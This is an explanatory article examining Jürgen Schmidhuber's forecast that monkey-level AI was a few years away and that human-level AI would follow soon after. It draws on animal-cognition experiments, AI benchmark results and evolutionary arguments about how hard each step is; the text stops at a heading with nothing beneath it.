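# Schmidhuber's forecast of monkey-level AI, with human-level AI a small step beyond

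## What Schmidhuber said, and how it was retold

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who works on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. In talks, interviews and essays in 2016 and 2017, he predicted that animal-level AI was a few years away and that human-level AI might follow soon after. Animal-level AI here means a machine that learns by itself to plan, reason and solve varied problems about as well as a crow or a small monkey. Human-level AI means a machine that can do about everything a human can, including manual work. He based the second prediction on evolution, which took billions of years to produce clever animals and only millions more to produce people. Either prediction could turn out right without the other, and he hedged them differently, but much of the hedging disappeared when others repeated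 the forecast.

Schmidhuber grew up in Bavaria and wanted to be a physicist like Einstein. In his teens he decided that it would be a bigger thing to "build a better physicist", as he told Bloomberg in a profile that forms the basis of *AGI in the Alps* (2018). He was about 15, according to his university biography, USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*. He has said ever since, in nearly the same words, that he plans to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. His 1987 diploma thesis in Munich was about programs that improve their own learning algorithms, and he still calls this a main drive of his research in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026). At the time of the forecast he was scientific director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and president of NNAISENSE, a company he had co-founded in 2014 to build a general-purpose AI.

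Schmidhuber's best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network for sequences such as speech, which he and his students developed from the early 1990s. Earlier networks had trouble learning from anything more than about ten steps back, because the correction signals that drive learning faded or grew out of control. LSTM keeps those signals steady over thousands of steps. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a December 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of telling "seven" from "eleven". The two words end alike, so the network has to remember a sound from about fifty steps earlier. By 2017 Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook were using LSTM in their products, which is probably a good part of why journalists were asking him about the future.

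Two other ideas, world models and artificial curiosity, matter more for the forecast. A world model is a network that learns to predict what will follow from the machine's actions, so that a second network, the controller, can plan before it acts. Artificial curiosity means rewarding the controller for experiments that improve the world model. In a 2015 question session on Reddit, excerpted in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, Schmidhuber called the model's learning progress the controller's "fun". This reward leads the machine to seek out things it cannot yet predict but could learn to. Schmidhuber's 2017 slides, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, describe PowerPlay, a later variant that continually searches for the simplest problem it still cannot solve.

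LSTM needs a teacher to supply the right answers during training. In *Falling Walls*, a Scientific American essay he wrote for a Berlin conference in November 2017, Schmidhuber said that this made it insufficient for a true AI, and that he had spent three decades working on more general machines that set their own goals. He then extrapolated "from this work" to an AI as smart as a little animal. So the first part of the forecast was about his own research on curious machines that teach themselves, and only indirectly about the speech recognisers and translators that had made him well known.

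### The statements of 2016 and 2017

Schmidhuber's earliest known statement of the forecast comes from a talk at DLD, a European technology conference, covered in 33rd Square's *Jürgen Schmidhuber Explains the Big Expectations of Artificial Intelligence* (18 January 2016). He made it again in InfoQ's *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* in March 2016, on the eve of the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Se-dol. In April 2017 he repeated the first part in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. The Berlin essay followed in November 2017, and a recording of his TEDx talk at Lake Como, *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything*, came out the same month. His wording on the timing was as follows.

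| Date | Occasion | Animal-level AI | Human-level AI after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | DLD talk, in 33rd Square | "a couple of years" | "very soon afterwards" |
| March 2016 | Interview with InfoQ | "within not so many years" | "a few years or decades later" |
| April 2017 | Interview with Deutsche Telekom | "another few years", not "many decades" | no date |
| November 2017 | Essay in Scientific American | "within not so many years" | "soon after" |
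| November 2017 | Schmidhuber at TEDxLakeComo | "in not so many years" | "just a few decades" |

Schmidhuber was fairly consistent about animal-level AI. After the "couple of years" of January 2016, he settled on "not so many years" and was still using that phrase twenty months later, so the predicted date moved later as time passed. When Deutsche Telekom asked him in an interview where AI would be in five years, he replied that it had not yet reached the level of a crow or a monkey. He added that LSTM was only a small part of what was needed to build "one of those really cool little monkeys", although he thought researchers now knew in principle how to get there. He couldn't say whether it would take exactly five years, but he said it would take at least a couple and did not think anyone would have to wait many decades.

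Both of those limits apply to monkey-level AI, though they could easily be misread as applying to human-level AI, which most interviewers wanted to know about. Schmidhuber gave no date for human-level AI in this interview. "A few years away" is a fair summary of what he expected for animal-level AI, as long as it is clear that he also allowed for a decade or two.

Some of Schmidhuber's confidence probably came from theory. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* he said that the essence of intelligence would fit into perhaps ten lines of pseudocode, and that after thirty years on the problem "we are rather close to the final solution". Someone who believes so little is left to find will tend to give short forecasts, but an outsider cannot check how much is still missing. Schmidhuber was less sure in a passage reproduced in *AGI in the Alps*, where he conceded that learning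 algorithms able to rewrite themselves without limit might need further breakthroughs before they became practical.

The predicted timing of human-level AI varied much more. It was "very soon afterwards" in January 2016 and "a few years or decades" by March. In November 2017 it was "soon after" in print and "just a few decades" on stage. If animal-level AI had arrived in 2020, "a few years" would put human-level AI around 2023, and "a few decades" would put it around 2050.

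He also used "may" in almost every version. He told InfoQ that the next step "may be not that huge" and that human-level AI "may" exist some years or decades after animal-level AI, hedging both the size of the step and its date. He used "may" in the essay and the TEDx talk as well. His boldest wording was in the DLD talk, where he said that "we can probably expect" human-level AI very soon after animal-level AI, but even there he had just said that the step "may not be that huge".

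In the Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber also used "soon" for a physical limit on computing that he reckoned the falling cost of computers would not approach before the next century. He justified the word by noting that a century is one percent of the 10,000 years of human civilisation. He put it in quotation marks, so he knew he was stretching it. But if he could call a century soon, he could also call a few decades soon, so the two statements of November 2017 need not conflict.

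The DLD talk contains another clue to the date. Schmidhuber told the audience that his children were born around the turn of the millennium and that actuaries expect them to live to see 2100. He said they would spend "a substantial fraction of their lives" in a world where the smartest beings were not human. If a third of a life counts as substantial, machines would have to overtake people by the late 2060s. That timeline is much looser than the "a couple of years" plus "very soon afterwards" he gave in the same talk.

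Schmidhuber was even less precise about the animal. At DLD and at Lake Como he spoke of a crow or a little monkey, and with InfoQ of just "a little animal". In the Berlin essay he described an AI "as smart as a little animal", then called it "monkey-level AI" in the next sentence. The only specific skill he mentioned was tool use, which he attributed to the crow. He seems to have had in mind a kind of learning that any clever animal could illustrate, in which the machine would build up its skills step by step and break new problems into parts it could already solve. The choice of animal matters only when he argues from the time evolution needed to get from monkeys to people, because that argument doesn't apply to crows.

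### How the press retold it

The best-known short version goes back to the WIRED2016 event. Reports of his talk there said that AI on a par with crows and capuchins (small, clever monkeys of Central and South America) would arrive in a few years, and that human-level AI would be "a small step" after that. In his own essay for WIRED UK that year, he wrote that this step "may be small" and could take "a few years or decades". He had told InfoQ much the same in March. The short version omits the "may" and the "or decades". It gives no date for the second step, so a reader who has just seen "a few years" will naturally apply it to that step too.

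The same talk was distorted much more badly in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. In the article's own quotations, Schmidhuber predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050, with AI colonising the galaxy "a few million years later". The headline applied the date for the factories to the colonisation of the galaxy. By the following year Schmidhuber had cut his figure for the galaxy to a few hundred thousand years, so these numbers shouldn't be given too much weight. Building self-replicating factories in space would presumably require machines at least as capable as human engineers, so his 2050 prediction implies human-level AI some time before that date.

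*The Hindu* changed the forecast more subtly. The newspaper interviewed Schmidhuber in Berlin and published the conversation that December as The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). In a sentence under the headline, he "prophesies" machines smarter than humans "in the next two decades". When the interviewer asked him for a date, he did not give one, but said he would be very surprised if there were no AIs smarter than ourselves "within a few decades". The newspaper had turned "a few" decades into two and presented his expectation as a prophecy. The published interview does not mention animal-level AI, so its readers would have seen the forecast of smarter-than-human AI without the milestone that was supposed to come first.

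Axios summarised an interview Schmidhuber gave the Guardian in 2017. It reported that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2050 and quoted him as saying that an intelligence like "a crow or a capuchin monkey" was not many years off.

When editors changed Schmidhuber's timing, they made the date earlier or the claim firmer. Only a handful of articles did this, and InfoQ and Deutsche Telekom both printed his answers at length with the qualifications intact. Schmidhuber himself gave the bold version in January 2016, before any of these headlines, when he used the phrases "a couple of years" and "very soon afterwards" in front of a conference audience. Anyone who wants to hold him to a short timeline can quote those words, as long as they add that he gave a longer one two months later.

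### Before 2016 and after 2017

Long before he mentioned crows and monkeys, Schmidhuber expected machines to overtake people. In about 2011, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he was asked how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would improve itself to vastly superhuman intelligence within hours or days. He answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed to be "almost there". In January 2012 he gave a talk in Lausanne on why 40,000 years of history dominated by *Homo sapiens* were about to end. The transcript is *When creative machines overtake man* (Schmidhuber, 2012).

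On Reddit in March 2015, he was much more cautious. None of the answers that FastML selected includes an animal milestone. Asked about the next five years, he said he was not sure when self-teaching networks would find serious use in real robots, but that it might happen in that time. He skipped the ten-year question as too difficult. For 2035, he expected small portable computers with roughly the power of a human brain, then wrote, "I must admit that I have no idea what is going to happen."

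Ten months later he was predicting animal-level AI within a couple of years. In between, he had published a report called *On Learning to Think*, about controllers that learn which parts of a world model to use and when to ignore it. When InfoQ asked whether machines could learn like a human, he said "Not yet, but perhaps soon" and pointed to that report. The report may well have made him bolder, although some of the difference could also be due to the change of audience, from researchers typing questions to a conference hall.

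Even in these two years he did not always mention the animals. In October 2016, he told Computer Vision News (2016) that machines might be better general problem solvers than humans "in not so many decades", which is close to the longer version of the forecast.

His last known use of the crow or the monkey as a milestone dates from November 2017. He may have gone on using it in talks that nobody wrote down, but in the long interviews of 2018 he used a different example. He told Bloomberg that in the "not-so-distant future" he would be able to talk to a little robot and teach it to assemble a smartphone by showing it how. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that December, he described these "little robots that learn like kids" in more detail. The robot watches him use the screwdriver, listens to his corrections, works out how to do the job with a body quite unlike his, and then finds faster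 ways of doing it. This is a harder test than the old one in at least one respect, since no crow or capuchin can follow spoken instructions for assembling a phone.

Schmidhuber still expected machines smarter than people in "the next few decades", the same period he had given *The Hindu* a year earlier. When he became chief scientific adviser to the Tokyo company Sakana AI in September 2026, he talked about robots and world models in his statement in the company's *The Next Frontier* (2026), but did not mention animals.

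## What "as smart as a capuchin" means, and whether AI has got there

Schmidhuber's idea of animal-level AI combines four abilities: self-directed learning, planning, reasoning, and breaking new problems into familiar parts. He gave no list of tasks or pass mark with the forecast. To check it, someone has to decide what each ability looks like in practice, then find out how well a small animal does at each.

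Self-directed learning is the ability closest to Schmidhuber's research. He explained it again on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2026 (transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2026). A baby, he said, "doesn't learn by downloading the web". It moves its hand, watches what changes, and slowly learns to predict the results of its "self-invented experiments". Planning builds on those predictions, because trying out actions in a good world model takes much less effort than trying them all in reality.

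Reasoning is the vaguest of the four. A fair minimum might be working out something the animal has neither seen nor tried, such as where food must be once it has rolled behind a wall. Breaking problems into parts is easier to picture. A monkey that can already lift a stone and steady a nut does not have to relearn either skill when it meets a new kind of nut. Language and school knowledge are not on the list. A machine could pass university exams and still fall short of this definition if people had supplied everything it learned from.

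### What capuchins and crows can do

Wild capuchins in Brazil crack nuts by laying them on a stone anvil and hitting them with another stone. For *Stone Anvil Damage by Wild Bearded Capuchins* (2014), Haslam, Cardoso and colleagues set up an unused sandstone anvil at a field site and recorded what the monkeys did to it. They needed about 38 blows for every ten palm nuts and eventually destroyed the anvil's surface.

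Cracking nuts takes more than persistence. *Wild Bearded Capuchin Monkeys (Sapajus libidinosus) Strategically Place Nuts* reports that the monkeys set the nut in a stable position before they strike. They also choose their hammers, and *Wild capuchin monkeys adjust stone tools according to changing nut properties* reports that their choice changes with the properties of the nut. In that field experiment, researchers laid out stones of five weights, from 50 to 400 grams, half a metre from an anvil with a cashew nut on it. They counted only the first stone a monkey picked in each trial and replaced every used stone, so that traces of earlier use could not guide the next choice.

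Capuchins may use tools without understanding why they work. In *Tool Use in Capuchin Monkeys*, Visalberghi and Trinca (1989) gave four captive capuchins sticks and a transparent tube with food inside. Three started pushing the food out without training. When they had to combine or modify the sticks first, they always succeeded eventually, but they kept making errors even after repeated trials. Visalberghi and Trinca distinguished performing a task from understanding it.

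The trap-tube task tests that distinction. The tube now has a hole with a small trap underneath, so a monkey that puts the stick in at the wrong end pushes the food into the trap. Visalberghi and Limongelli gave four capuchins 140 trials each in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994). All four could already push food out of a plain tube, but three did no better than chance.

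Chimpanzees did somewhat better. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found two that chose the correct end in advance, and a second experiment ruled out that they were only going by distance. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that an animal can also succeed by always pushing food away from the trap. Chimpanzees tended to do this even when experimenters turned the trap upside down so that it could not catch anything. Adult humans make the same mistake, so making it is weak evidence that an animal doesn't understand traps.

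The results of a newer experiment, described in *Fairly flexible* (2025), are more favourable to the monkeys. They had to pull rods to get a reward, and an efficient animal would pull only the rods directly beneath the reward. Of 23 monkeys, all but one of them capuchins, 21 got the reward at the first attempt, but only seven did so efficiently. In an earlier study with the same design, 11 of 13 chimpanzees and gorillas were efficient the first time. Seventeen of the capuchins did well enough to go on to the next phase, which the researchers took as a sign of possible causal understanding.

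The best-known test for crows is based on Aesop's fable of the thirsty crow that drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water. For *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014), Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues caught six wild New Caledonian crows and taught them to drop stones down a tube, so the birds did not work out stone-dropping for themselves. They then floated a piece of meat out of reach and gave the birds six choices, with 20 trials of each.

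The crows put 76% of their stones into a tube of water when the alternative was a tube of sand. They chose sinking objects over floating ones 88% of the time and solid objects over hollow ones 89% of the time. They also quickly learned to avoid a tube whose water was too low for the stones to help. They failed two of the tasks, however. They showed no preference for a narrow tube over a wide one, although each block raised the water four times as far in the narrow tube. They performed at chance when the tube with the meat had a hidden connection to one of its neighbours, a puzzle that most eight-year-old children solve. Jelbert and colleagues judged the crows' overall understanding comparable to that of children aged five to seven.

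So the standard is rather uneven. A machine that fails the trap-tube task could still be as smart as a capuchin, because most of the capuchins failed it too. The animals' learning speed may be harder to match than their scores, since the crows learned most of these rules within 20 trials.

### Giving machines the same tests

In 2019, researchers in Britain and Spain turned experiments like these into a contest for AI, the Animal-AI Olympics. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arena with realistic physics, containing walls, ramps, pushable blocks and coloured balls that stand for food. Each contestant is a program that receives an image of the arena as pixels and controls a small sphere, which can only move forwards or backwards and turn. The contest had 300 tasks in three variants each, and a program passed a test if it collected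 enough food before time ran out.

Sixty teams had four months to train their programs. The teams knew which objects could appear but not what the tests would be, so their programs were roughly in the position of an animal facing an unfamiliar apparatus. The organisers published the results by type of task on the contest's website, Animal-AI Olympics, and a selection is below.

| Task | What the program has to do | Best score | Average of the top ten teams |
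|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | Find food in one of two arms it cannot see at once | 9 of 9 | 66% |
| Y-maze | Choose the better of two visible rewards | 61 of 69 | 76% |
| Numerosity | Go to the compartment with the most food | 45 of 90 | 43% |
| Delayed gratification | Pass up a small reward for a bigger one later | 16 of 30 | 34% |
| Detour | Go around an obstacle to reach food | 12 of 36 | 12% |
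| Object permanence | Go after food that has moved out of sight | 23 of 90 | 9% |
| Tool use | Push blocks to get at the food | 10 of 90 | 2% |

The programs could do little more than steer towards food they saw. Chicks a few days old keep track of hidden objects, but the best program managed it in only about a quarter of the tests. Some failures had little to do with reasoning. Many programs ignored food in the upper half of their view, probably because the food in their training had always been on the ground. The winning program already contained an LSTM layer, Schmidhuber's best-known invention.

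Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, 2022) checked whether the tests were fair by having 52 children aged six to ten play 40 of them as a computer game, and comparing the children with 30 of the programs. Children and programs were about equally good at simple navigation. The children were clearly better at detours, at hidden objects and at working out by elimination where food had to be. Both did badly at tool use, so the programs' very low score there is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

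*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the contest's results disappointing and introduces a version in which the simulated animal has limbs. That would bring the test closer to real tool use, since a rolling sphere can push a block but cannot pick up a stone and crack a nut.

A later experiment, reported by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) in *The Animal-AI Environment*, tested Dreamer-v3, which is closer to Schmidhuber's own approach because it learns a world model and uses it to improve its behaviour. Dreamer-v3 practised on one variant of every task, an advantage the original contestants did not have. It would still have come only 25th out of 64, two places ahead of a hand-written program that followed a few simple rules. This is a poor result for world models but not a decisive one, because Dreamer-v3 trained for 25 million steps and the contest winner for 70 million, and Voudouris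 and colleagues expected more practice and a better-designed course of training to help.

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested the large language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same arena. At each step, the model received a picture, wrote out its reasoning and replied with commands to move a certain distance or turn through a certain angle. The models tried the children's 40 tasks three times each. They passed some of the easiest tests and almost none of the harder ones, and they consistently did worse than the children. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no notable difference.

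Clumsiness explains some of this. A model that turned around got no picture during the turn and could miss food to one side. Models often just missed a ball they were aiming at, and they had at most 30 sets of commands per task, while the children could adjust their course at every moment. The models also date from 2024, and no results for newer ones in this arena seem to have appeared, so the scores don't show how models of late 2026 would do.

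### Whether there is a capuchin level

Kevin Kelly argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "there is no ladder of intelligence". He asked readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody can, he wrote, because there are many kinds of thinking and no single measure for them all. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. The roboticist Alan Winfield made much the same point in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), arguing that intelligence is not one thing that animals have more or less of. If they are right, "as smart as a capuchin" may not name a particular level, and a machine could remain better than the monkey in some respects and worse in others indefinitely.

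Animal experiments suggest that skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at another. Crows that understood the difference between solid and hollow objects did not understand the difference between wide and narrow tubes, and capuchins that choose their hammers carefully can do very badly at tasks involving a trap. Schmidhuber mentioned crows and monkeys as if they were interchangeable, but an AI that matched one might not match the other.

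Researchers could still define capuchin level without ranking intelligence on a single scale. They could pick a varied set of tasks, measure how capuchins do on each, and say that a machine has reached capuchin level when a single system does at least as well on all of them without special training for any. A driving test similarly sets a pass mark for a mix of abilities. The scores can also show where a machine falls short. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a method for inferring a profile of separate abilities from task results, and applies it to 68 contestants on 69 tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, without any knowledge of how the contestants were built.

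This answers Kelly on the first part of the forecast, but whoever chooses the tasks decides where the threshold lies. A set of mazes would leave out nut-cracking, for example, and a set that required hands would rule out every crow. A more basic problem is that in 2022 Voudouris and colleagues could compare programs with animals only indirectly, though they wanted to test real animals in the Animal-AI arena one day, perhaps with joysticks or touchscreens. Without a capuchin's score on the same tests, even a program that passed all 900 would not strictly have shown that it matched a capuchin.

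### Machines at the end of 2026

AI is now far too good at abstract work to be measured against monkeys. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many results in theoretical computer science had relied on this hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The following month METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Such work requires planning, reasoning and breaking a problem into parts, so in text and code machines have three of Schmidhuber's four abilities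 in abundance.

Robots are much more uneven. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this was a proof of concept in one kind of job. Breadth matters more for a comparison with a monkey, and robots do worse across varied tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid body and ten different tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Robohub reported in October 2026 that no robot system could reliably do the laundry from start to finish.

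None of these tests measures capuchin-level intelligence, and a monkey would do badly at packing car parts. But a capuchin can climb, forage, handle unfamiliar objects and choose a suitable stone for cracking a nut, all with the same brain and body. No machine has yet shown that range in a way most researchers would accept. The first part of the forecast has therefore not come true in the sense Schmidhuber meant, nearly eleven years after he told an audience it was "a couple of years" away. His looser version, that nobody would have to wait many decades, could still come true.

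Machines reached expert level in mathematics and programming before anyone had built a convincing artificial monkey, whereas Schmidhuber had expected them to match a small animal first and people afterwards. These machines also had a great deal of human help, since a large language model begins by learning from text that people wrote. When the podcast's host asked whether such a model could by itself lead to human-level AI, Schmidhuber answered with "a clear no", although he thought it could serve as the world model in a larger system.

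Schmidhuber said in the interview transcribed by StationLM that the only AI that works well is "the AI behind your screen", and that no machine in the physical world can do everything a little boy or a plumber can. He apparently made the same argument a month earlier, in June. The notes for his interview on The Information Bottleneck, *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), describe today's systems as superhuman on a screen and helpless at a leaky pipe. These standards are higher than the ones he set in 2016. A robot that cannot mend a pipe could still have reached animal level, since a crow cannot mend one either.

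Schmidhuber blames the delay mainly on robots' bodies. Computing has become about ten times cheaper every five years, or a million times cheaper in thirty years. He estimates that robots have become perhaps three times better since Japan's walking machines of 25 years ago. A human hand has millions of sensors and heals when it is cut, and engineers have nothing like it. About twenty years ago, he says, his group worked with a baby-like robot from a laboratory in northern Italy. It was supposed to set its own goals and invent its own experiments, the kind of learning he had in mind for animal-level AI. After three experiments a tendon in one of its fingers broke, and a technician had to repair it. He also concedes that his company NNAISENSE was "probably too ambitious for that time".

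The broken finger explains a good deal. A machine cannot learn like a baby if its experiments often end in repairs, and training on text from the web cost much less. But the programs in the Animal-AI Olympics had simulated bodies that never broke, and they could practise as often as their makers could afford. Most of them still lost track of food that rolled behind a wall. GPT-6.2 Astra, also using a simulated body, failed 39 of its 100 attempts. Better hands would give robots far more experience to learn from, but part of the problem is probably the software.

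## The argument that the step from monkey to human is short

Schmidhuber's reason for expecting human-level AI soon after animal-level AI came from the history of life, not from his own research. Written out in full, the evolutionary argument in his 2016 essay for WIRED UK goes like this:

1. Evolution took billions of years to produce smart animals.
2. It needed only a few million more to produce humans.
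3. A step that took evolution little time will also be easy for engineers.
4. Technology develops faster than life does, because engineers drop dead ends sooner.

The last step, from animal-level AI to human-level AI, may therefore be small. This argument depends mostly on the assumption that what evolved quickly is easy to engineer, which is also the hardest part to check.

### Brooks and Humphrys

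Roboticists made this argument long before Schmidhuber. Rodney Brooks of MIT built small robots that reacted directly to what their sensors picked up, at a time when most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols. He defended his approach in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) by pointing to the timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Moving and sensing took most of that time to evolve, so Brooks concluded that they must be the hard part, and that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive.

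Brooks knew that the same dates allow another reading. Perhaps evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case AI researchers could skip animal-level abilities and start with symbols. He rejected this because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots like his. The alternative has since done better than he expected, because large language models are far ahead of robots in most kinds of abstract work. Brooks could still reply that these models learn from text written by people with bodies.

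Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, started from the same premise but made the opposite forecast. In *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, Humphrys (1997) told an audience in Cambridge that evolution needed 3 billion years to produce apes and only about 2 million more for language. He thought language and reasoning might be "fairly trivial" for a creature that could already find its way around. But he did not expect human-level AI in his listeners' lifetimes, and guessed the field might have another one or two hundred years to run.

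His reason was culture. Early humans lived among others like themselves, on a planet with room for them to develop languages by trial and error. A robot alone in a laboratory has none of this, and nobody can give millions of robots the space to form their own societies. Humphrys therefore expected the project to fail somewhere around *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species. In a later talk, *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, Humphrys (2000) suggested that most human intelligence resides in other people, books and machines. He put animal-level AI in the early 21st century but still asked whether there would be a robotic chimpanzee by 2100.

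Humphrys assumed that machines would have to develop their own culture. Language models learned from human culture instead, so that obstacle now looks much smaller. Still, he and Schmidhuber used almost the same dates to reach forecasts at least several decades apart, so the dates alone are weak evidence for either forecast.

### A few million years since what?

"A few million years" is about right if the smart animal is a chimpanzee. Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) puts the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees at 6 million years ago. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, brain size changed little while our ancestors were starting to walk upright, and its fourfold growth began only 2.5 million years ago.

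But the animals in Schmidhuber's forecast were the capuchin and the crow. The ancestors of capuchins and humans separated roughly 40 million years ago, and those of crows and humans about 300 million years ago.

These dates are only a rough guide to the length of the step, because the common ancestor was not a capuchin, and capuchins have had the same 40 million years to change as we have. If the ancestor was less clever than a modern capuchin, our line reached capuchin level some time after the split, and the remaining step took less than 40 million years. The comparison makes little sense for crows, because crows and humans became clever separately, so no ancestor of ours was at the crow stage.

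The choice of animal makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose engineers need 70 years to reach animal level, and the step from there to human level takes the same fraction of that time as it did in evolution. Life had existed for about 3.46 billion years when the capuchin's ancestors split from ours, and another 40 million have passed since. The last step would then take engineers 70 × 40/3,460 = 0.8 years, or about ten months. The table repeats this calculation for the other animals, and then for a later starting point.

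| Animal | Split from the human line | Time to human level, counting from the first life | Time to human level, counting from the first brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6 million years ago | 6 weeks | 8 or 9 months |
| Capuchin | 40 million years ago | 10 months | 5 years |
| Crow | 300 million years ago | 6 or 7 years | 70 years |

The last column starts 600 million years ago, the economist Robin Hanson's rough date for the first animal brains, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). That is probably a fairer starting point because computers run on electricity, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, so engineers do not have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. The last step looks tiny mainly because most of Schmidhuber's "billions of years" passed before there were any animals.

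Strict proportion gives answers ranging from six weeks to 70 years, so it is not much use for setting a date, and Schmidhuber didn't use it that way. His "few years or decades" is much looser than the ten months he could have claimed for a capuchin, and closer to the result from the later starting point.

### Does quick mean easy?

Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and Shulman and Bostrom note that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. So clever animals may have taken a long time to evolve only because cleverness was seldom a net advantage. An engineer who wants intelligence can select for it from the start. This supports Schmidhuber's point that technology moves faster than evolution, but it also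 makes the time a step took to evolve weaker evidence of how difficult it was.

The same doubt applies to short steps. Once our ancestors relied on intelligence to survive, they may have competed with one another mostly on intelligence, so that a few million years contained an unusual amount of selection for it. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long expected a rapid rise in machine intelligence, takes this seriously but thinks there are limits to it. A new gene that gives its carriers an advantage *s* in a population of *N* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. Genes that depend on one another also have to spread one after another. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees,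 which leaves little time for evolution to build a complicated new organ of thought.

A more awkward problem is that evolution may have been lucky. Even if intelligence like ours evolved on only one in a vast number of planets with life, the only beings able to look back at how it happened would be on those planets, and they would all find that evolution had succeeded. Because of this selection effect, our existence may be very weak evidence of how difficult we were to produce.

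Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main methods with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. A woman learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she had been picked at random from everyone who exists. The first ten rooms hold everyone if the coin landed heads but only 1% of people if it landed tails, so she should be about 99% sure of heads. The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is evidence for the outcome with more people. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

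Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should think that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because then there are more observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is almost no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so the argument has to depend on the details of the fossil record.

One of those details is the length of each stage, which can mislead, as Hanson showed with an example about locks. Imagine that many people each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even if one of the locks would normally take a million years, the successful people will have opened it in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, because anyone slower ran out of time. The very hard locks therefore all appear to take about the same time. Likewise, a short gap between apes and humans in our own history does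 not prove that the step was easy.

The model also gives Schmidhuber some support. It defines a hard step as one that evolution would normally need longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime to achieve. Where evolution did complete all the hard steps, they should be spread out over long periods, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees. This rules out a series of hard steps between apes and people, but it allows for one, which would be enough to make the transition hard for evolution.

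How often an ability evolved may be a better clue to how hard it was to evolve than how long it took. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became good at learning, and many of them use tools. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Animal-level intelligence therefore can't have been extremely hard to evolve once there were nervous systems, unless that ancestor's nervous system was itself an exceptional stroke of luck. There is no similar evidence that human-level intelligence evolved more than once. Shulman acknowledged in a set of slides that reaching it from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus might be a hard step. This reading of evolution is close to the reverse of Schmidhuber's, since it makes animal-level intelligence easier to evolve than the step from there to human level.

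It is not conclusive either, because the first species to reach human level may stop others from following. Humans have wiped out many of their possible rivals, including every other kind of human.

### A bigger monkey brain or a new kind of mind

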